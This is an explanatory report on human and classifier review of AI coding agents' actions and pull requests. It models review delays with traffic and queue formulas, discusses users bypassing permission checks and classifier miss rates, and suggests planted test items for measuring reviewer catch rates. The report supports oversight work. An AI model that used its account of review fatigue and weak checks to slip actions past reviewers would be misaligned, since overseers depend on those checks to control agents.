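Auto mode gives users a third choice, almost as fast as no review but with some protection. The payroll company Gusto adopted it because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks entirely. Auto mode also suspends users' broadest approval rules, so the classifier checks commands they had approved in advance.

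Whether replacing human review with a classifier makes an organisation safer depends on how often its users bypassed review before. Suppose users bypass review in a quarter of sessions, reviewers catch every dangerous action in the rest, and dangerous actions are equally common in both. Human review then stops 75 percent of dangerous actions, while a classifier that misses 17 percent would stop 83 percent if everyone used it. If nobody had bypassed review, the switch would make the organisation less safe, because reviewers would have caught every dangerous action.

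Organisations can also keep some limits on users who bypass approval. In Claude Code, rules that deny specific actions apply in every mode, according to Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes*.

Another approach is to reduce the need for approval. YoloFS, a file system built for the study of the 290 reports, holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts or discards them all at the end. It still asks before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. The final review could still be long, and a tired user might accept everything.

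### Whether faster review brings more work

Widening a road can attract new traffic, because when journeys are quicker, people make trips they would otherwise have made at another time, by another route or not at all. Transport researchers call this induced demand. Faster review could similarly lead people to give agents more work. If the team grew from ten reviewers to 18 and the shorter wait led people to give agents 20 percent more work, demand would rise from 150 requests an hour to 180, the larger team's full capacity.

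Some of this increase would happen even if nobody changed their behaviour. In the example of 200 agents that stop for an answer, ten reviewers receive only 100 requests an hour. A manager who staffed for that figure with 15 percent slack would hire two more people, and latency would still be 40 minutes. With 20 reviewers, the same agents would send about 180 requests an hour.

Bartolucci and Vivo keep demand fixed in their model but suggest making it depend on the wait. They expect AI could make requests easier to submit and bring more marginal cases into the queue. Long waits might drive people away or lead them to resubmit their requests.

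Anthropic reports about 25 percent more pull requests from business users who adopted auto mode, which is the closest thing to a measurement here. The increase is consistent with induced demand, since agents that stop less often can finish more work. But Anthropic describes no experiment behind the figure, and developers who already relied heavily on agents may have been more likely to adopt auto mode because they had the most to gain from it. The figure also doesn't account for the size or value of the pull requests, and an agent that splits the same work into smaller pieces would produce more of them.

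If auto mode did cause the whole increase, some of the review work would move from permission prompts to pull requests. A team of ten that had been receiving 80 pull requests an hour would receive 100. Under Akçelik's function, its average latency over an eight-hour shift would rise from about 8 minutes to 18, even though the team ran its queue the same way as before.

The August change of default could provide better evidence. Anthropic switched Team plans to auto mode before Enterprise plans, so a researcher with access to the data could compare how pull requests changed on each plan over the same weeks. Counting all users, whether or not they kept the new default, would avoid comparing people who chose auto mode with people who did not.

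## Fitting a delay forecast and testing it against records

A team with a few months of logs can use them to help choose between the BPR curve and a queue model. It can fit each model to the first part of the record and see which one better forecasts the rest.

### Logging and plotting

The log needs three timestamps for each request: when it became ready for review, when a reviewer opened it, and when the reviewer decided. Suppose a request becomes ready at 10:00, and a reviewer opens it at 10:50 and approves it at 10:56. The latency is 56 minutes, with 50 minutes of waiting and six of review. Without the opening time, this request would look the same as one that waited six minutes and took 50 to review.

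These times are harder to get for pull requests because developers sometimes open one before finishing the code. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of coding agents at a fintech startup, measures the time from opening to the first approval by someone other than the author, and warns that this includes time spent writing the code. The first review in the log may also come from a program, so the log has to record whether each review came from a person. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that AI reviewers typically responded within one to five minutes.

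The next step is to plot average latency twice, once against the load ratio and once against hours since overload began, grouping requests by arrival time. Suppose the ten reviewers receive 150 requests an hour. If the BPR curve is right, latency stays at 10.6 minutes all day. If requests pile up, the wait grows by half an hour for every hour of overload. If reviewers hurry, latency may stay near ten minutes, but the time per review falls from 6 minutes to 3.8.

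The plot against load ratio is not enough by itself to distinguish the BPR curve from a fluid queue. Between load ratios of 1.2 and 1.5, the BPR delay rises by a factor of 2.44, while the average wait in a fluid queue rises by a factor of 2.5 for overloads of equal length. Few teams have records precise enough to detect this difference. It is clearer between 1.5 and 2, where the BPR delay rises by a factor of 3.2 and the fluid queue's average wait by a factor of 2, and clearest in the plot against hours of overload.

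### Fitting a and b with logarithms

To fit the BPR curve, a forecaster divides latency by the unloaded review time and subtracts 1, which leaves a·x^b. Taking logarithms gives

ln(t/t0 − 1) = ln a + b ln x

This is a straight line with slope b and intercept ln a. The table shows an invented data set for the ten reviewers. Its latencies come from the queue formula used earlier, with exponentially distributed review times averaging six minutes.

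| Load ratio x | Average latency t (min) | t/t0 − 1 | ln x | ln(t/t0 − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6.15 | 0.025 | −0.511 | −3.689 |
| 0.7 | 6.44 | 0.073 | −0.357 | −2.613 |
| 0.8 | 7.23 | 0.205 | −0.223 | −1.585 |
| 0.9 | 10.01 | 0.668 | −0.105 | −0.403 |

The least-squares line through these points has a slope of 8.0 and an intercept of 0.33, so b is 8.0 and a is e^0.33, or about 1.4. The fitted curve is within half a minute of all four latencies. The exponent b is twice its standard value and a is nine times its standard value, although the data describe an ordinary queue.

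Taking logarithms magnifies small errors at low loads. A six-second error in t0, putting it at 6.1 minutes, would change the fitted b from 8.0 to 10.6. Sampling noise in real data would make this worse. At a load ratio of 0.6, the average wait is nine seconds, but the average review time over an hour's 60 requests has a standard error of about 46 seconds. In many hours, average latency would be below t0 and the logarithm would be undefined. Dropping those hours would bias the fit upwards. It is safer to replace t/t0 − 1 with the logged waiting time divided by t0, and to pool hours with similar loads.

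Another method is to fix the exponent. *Impacts of Covid-19 mode shift on road traffic* (2020) sets it at 4, which makes travel time a linear function of the fourth power of volume, and estimates the free-flow time by linear regression. On the invented data, this method gives an unloaded review time of 4.8 minutes instead of 6. It also cannot be used to test whether delay rises with the fourth power of volume, because it assumes that it does.

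*Congestion Reduction in EV Charger Placement Using Traffic Equilibrium Models* (2025) fits the free-flow time, capacity, a and b together by nonlinear least squares, using delays from a queue simulator. This avoids taking logarithms, but volume data alone cannot separate a from capacity. With b = 4, a capacity of 100 and a = 0.15 give the same curve as a capacity of 80 and a = 0.061. A review team should therefore measure capacity by timing reviews and leave it out of the fit.

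Akçelik's function has only the delay parameter J to fit. Rearranging the function gives

J = c × d × (1 − x + 2d/T)/x

where d is the average wait in hours, c is capacity and T is the length of the period. For the invented point at a load ratio of 0.9 and an eight-hour shift, J is 0.87. Estimates from far above capacity are unreliable because 1 − x and 2d/T nearly cancel. The fluid queue needs no fitting once capacity is known.

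### Extending the fit above capacity

The fitted BPR curve starts to underestimate waits before the team reaches capacity. At a load ratio of 0.95, it gives a wait of 5.5 minutes, but the queue that produced the data has an average wait of 9.9 minutes. The next table compares the curve's waits above capacity with those in a fluid queue.

| Load ratio | BPR curve fitted below capacity | Fluid queue, one-hour overload | Fluid queue, eight-hour overload |
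|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 36 min | 6 min | 48 min |
| 1.5 | 3 h 35 min | 15 min | 2 h |
| 2.0 | 36 h | 30 min | 4 h |

Waits below capacity come from random variation, so the four data points give no information about the backlog that builds up in an overload. The six-second error in t0 would also raise the forecast at a load ratio of 1.5 from about 3.5 hours to 15 hours.

The comparison favours the queue model because the invented data came from a queue. But it shows that a curve can fit closely below capacity and still have large errors above it. Akçelik's function avoids these errors because it includes T as an input.

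Fitting a curve to forecast delay during overloads requires data from overloaded hours. *Traffic Assignment Problem for Footpath Networks with Bidirectional Links* (2020) had to estimate pedestrian demand for such periods before fitting its curves, but a review team that logs arrivals can skip that step.

### Testing on a later period

Suppose the log covers twelve weeks. The forecaster estimates capacity, t0, a, b and J from the first eight weeks and then holds them fixed. The forecaster runs each model on the actual arrivals and staffing for the last four weeks and compares the average latency it predicts for every hour with the log. Using actual arrivals keeps errors in the delay model separate from errors in forecasting demand.

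The forecaster should split the log into fitting and test sets by date, not at random. Requests in the same backlog share the same delay, so a random split would put near-copies of the same observation in both sets. For the same reason, 1,200 requests from one overloaded day are closer to one independent observation than to 1,200.

The test weeks also need overloads of different lengths from those in the fitting weeks, to show whether the fitted BPR curve is accurate only for overloads of the usual length. A curve fitted to two-hour overloads at 150 requests an hour would forecast a 30-minute average wait for a six-hour overload at the same rate, but the actual average would be 90 minutes.

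Average error alone is a poor score because it can hide large errors on the worst days. Bartolucci and Vivo recommend that studies of AI-assisted work report the full distribution of service times, including later corrections. A forecaster can similarly compare the 90th percentile of forecast latency with that of actual latency. Each model should also beat a simple guess, such as last week's latency at the same hour.

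### Requests that are still waiting

A log of completed reviews makes an overloaded team look faster than it is. At 150 requests an hour for eight hours, the ten reviewers decide 800 of 1,200 requests by the end of the shift. Those 800 waited an average of 1 hour 20 minutes. The other 400 will wait an average of 3 hours 20 minutes if the team stays late to finish them, which brings the average for all 1,200 to two hours. The log omits every request that arrived in the last 2 hours 40 minutes of the shift, and those requests have the longest waits.

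Adding the open requests at their current age does not help, because they have also waited an average of 1 hour 20 minutes so far. The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which treats each open request's current age as the minimum for its final wait. Here it gives 1 hour 36 minutes, which is still too short. The method assumes reviewers will reach an open request as quickly as they reached earlier ones of the same age, but in a growing queue they take longer.

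The safest course is to wait until reviewers have decided every request from the period. If that is not possible, the forecaster can estimate each open request's remaining wait by dividing the number of requests ahead of it by capacity.

Studies of agent-written pull requests often leave out the unfinished ones when measuring delay. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) calculates the time to a decision only for pull requests that developers had merged or closed. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) counts open pull requests as a separate outcome but times only the merged ones. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) reports the median time to a first comment for the 7,408 pull requests that received feedback, so pull requests that everybody ignored don't affect the median.

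*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) shows how much the cutoff date can affect a comparison of agent and human pull requests in the same repositories. The agent records ended on 30 July 2025, but Russo collected the human outcomes in June 2026, which gave human pull requests up to eleven more months to be resolved. When Russo applied the July cutoff to both groups, 8.1 percent of the resolved human pull requests were reclassified as open. The variation in resolution time between repositories was 1.39 times as large for agents as for humans before this correction, and 1.76 times as large after it. Russo did not fit a survival model, so the study does not describe the longest waits.

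### Records of agent-written pull requests

Russo's agent data come from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. The main sample has 33,596 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Of those that were merged, 57.7 percent were merged within six minutes of opening, so the median is under six minutes, but it does not show how long human review takes. Merged pull requests with at least one review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. This is also an uncertain measure of human review, because the reviews and comments include those from bots.

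Wait times also differed greatly between repositories. For waits of several hours, an agent pull request's typical wait was about 2.8 times as long in a repository one standard deviation slower than average. If the slower repositories were also the busier ones, a plot that combined them would show waits rising with load, even if no repository slowed down when its own load rose. A forecaster should therefore fit each team separately.

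Russo's records do not show how much time reviewers had, so nobody can calculate a load ratio from them. The records are also not enough to distinguish a fourth-power rise in delay from a growing backlog. Many merges had no visible review, but the records do not show whether heavy load was the reason.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed public repositories for longer and found that human review became more common. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from more than 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review became less common over a similar period. Agarwal and colleagues also cite research in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

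Researchers disagree partly because they define review differently. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the developer who started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1 percent of agent pull requests. Whether agent pull requests get more or less independent review than human ones depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer. A team that wants to detect lighter review therefore has to decide what counts as review before looking at the trend.

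Approval can also be fast because the changes are easy. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review, and that those from contributors who owned little of the code got through especially quickly. The study suggests that many of these changes were easy.

The company study comes closest to testing how load affects delay. Cycle time rose even though more work skipped human review, so a queue may have formed even as review became lighter. But comparing two periods cannot determine the curve's exponent, especially when nobody knows the reviewers' capacity.

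Timestamps also cannot show whether anyone read the code. *Who Approved This?* therefore includes a private survey of the startup's two engineers on whether they read every changed line of agent-built pull requests. A larger team could ask the same question each month and compare the answers with the time per review.

### arXiv's moderators

arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, has a human review queue with a much longer public history. Volunteer moderators check submissions before they appear. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The most recent of these months also produced almost 9,000 support tickets. Growth was uneven across subjects. According to Avasthi (2026), submissions in the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold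 in two years.

Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that low-quality submissions could delay good papers "for days or weeks". But fi-le (2026), a blogger whose own paper was on hold, measured the delay for 63,847 papers announced since 2015 and found no sustained increase. Delays varied widely. In the category Computers and Society, the median was two working days, the mean was six, and one paper in ten took about 21 days or more.

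Both accounts can be true, because long delays for a small share of papers may barely change the overall figure. The measurements also include only papers that arXiv announced, not those on hold or rejected, and they stop in July, before September's record. New papers normally appear only from Sunday to Thursday, according to arXiv's help page *Availability of submissions*, so a moderator could take six hours instead of one without changing the measured delay.

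A large overload that lasted for months should still have been visible in the records. If arXiv could handle 30,000 submissions a month and received 40,000, the delay would grow by about ten days every month. The recorded delay stayed flat, which is evidence against a general overload of that size before July. The flat delay does not favour the BPR curve over an ordinary queue, because a queue with enough capacity would also have a flat delay. Moderators could also have kept the delay flat by spending less time on each paper, and the records do not include that time.

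#### The cap of two papers a month

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two submissions a month and three active ones at a time. Rejected submissions count towards the limit. Boboris describes it as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

Submissions still rose, to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October has one more day than September, so the daily rate rose by only about one percent. One month is too short to show what would have happened without the cap. The cap applies to the person who submits a paper, not to every author, and telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting.

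The cap makes submissions a less reliable measure of demand. A researcher who writes four papers a month on their own can submit only two, so their backlog grows by two papers a month that don't appear in arXiv's records. If moderation delays shorten after October, part of the reason may be that papers are waiting with their authors instead of in the moderation queue. Avasthi objects that moderators' available time now determines how much science enters the record each month.

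Earlier restrictions also complicate the comparison. Gault reports that arXiv tightened its rules on review articles and position papers in computer science in late 2025, required endorsements for new authors in January 2026, and announced one-year bans for AI slop in May. If the delay stayed flat during those months, it could be partly because these restrictions kept some papers from reaching the moderators.

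engrXiv, a smaller server for engineering papers, responded by rejecting more. In engrXiv's *wrap of 2025* (2025), the moderators report declining roughly half of submissions after an influx of plausible but poor AI-written papers. Patent examiners with less time approved more, so heavy demand does not always push decisions in the same direction. engrXiv gives no waiting times, so its experience cannot show which delay curve is right.

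### Warning signs between tests

A team also needs figures it can check every day or week. Most come from the log, but measuring the catch rate requires planted test items, which are requests that look harmful but do nothing if a reviewer approves them. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 75 to 45 percent, a team needs about 40 planted items before the fall and 40 after it. Reviewing 40 items at six minutes each takes four hours.

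The examples in the table use the ten reviewers.

| Warning sign | What it reveals | False comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the oldest open request | A growing backlog, or requests that reviewers keep passing over. After four hours at 150 requests an hour, the oldest has waited 1 h 20 min. | A request that arrives at that moment will wait 2 h. With a half-hour timeout, the oldest age never exceeds 30 minutes, however many requests expire. |
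| Arrivals divided by completions | Whether the backlog is growing. The ratio is 1.5 when 150 requests arrive and reviewers decide 100. | It falls to 0.8 when arrivals drop to 80 an hour, even if 400 requests are still open. It stays near 1 if agents stop while they wait, or if reviewers keep up by reading less. |
| Approval rate by position in a session | Possible fatigue or habit, if approvals rise late in the session while the mix of requests stays the same. | A steady rate can mean that reviewers were careless from the start. |
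| Catch rate on planted test items | Whether reviewers stop harmful actions, which latency cannot show. | Reviewers may recognise the test items, or real dangers may be harder to spot. If reviewers catch 15 of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from 53 to 89 percent. |
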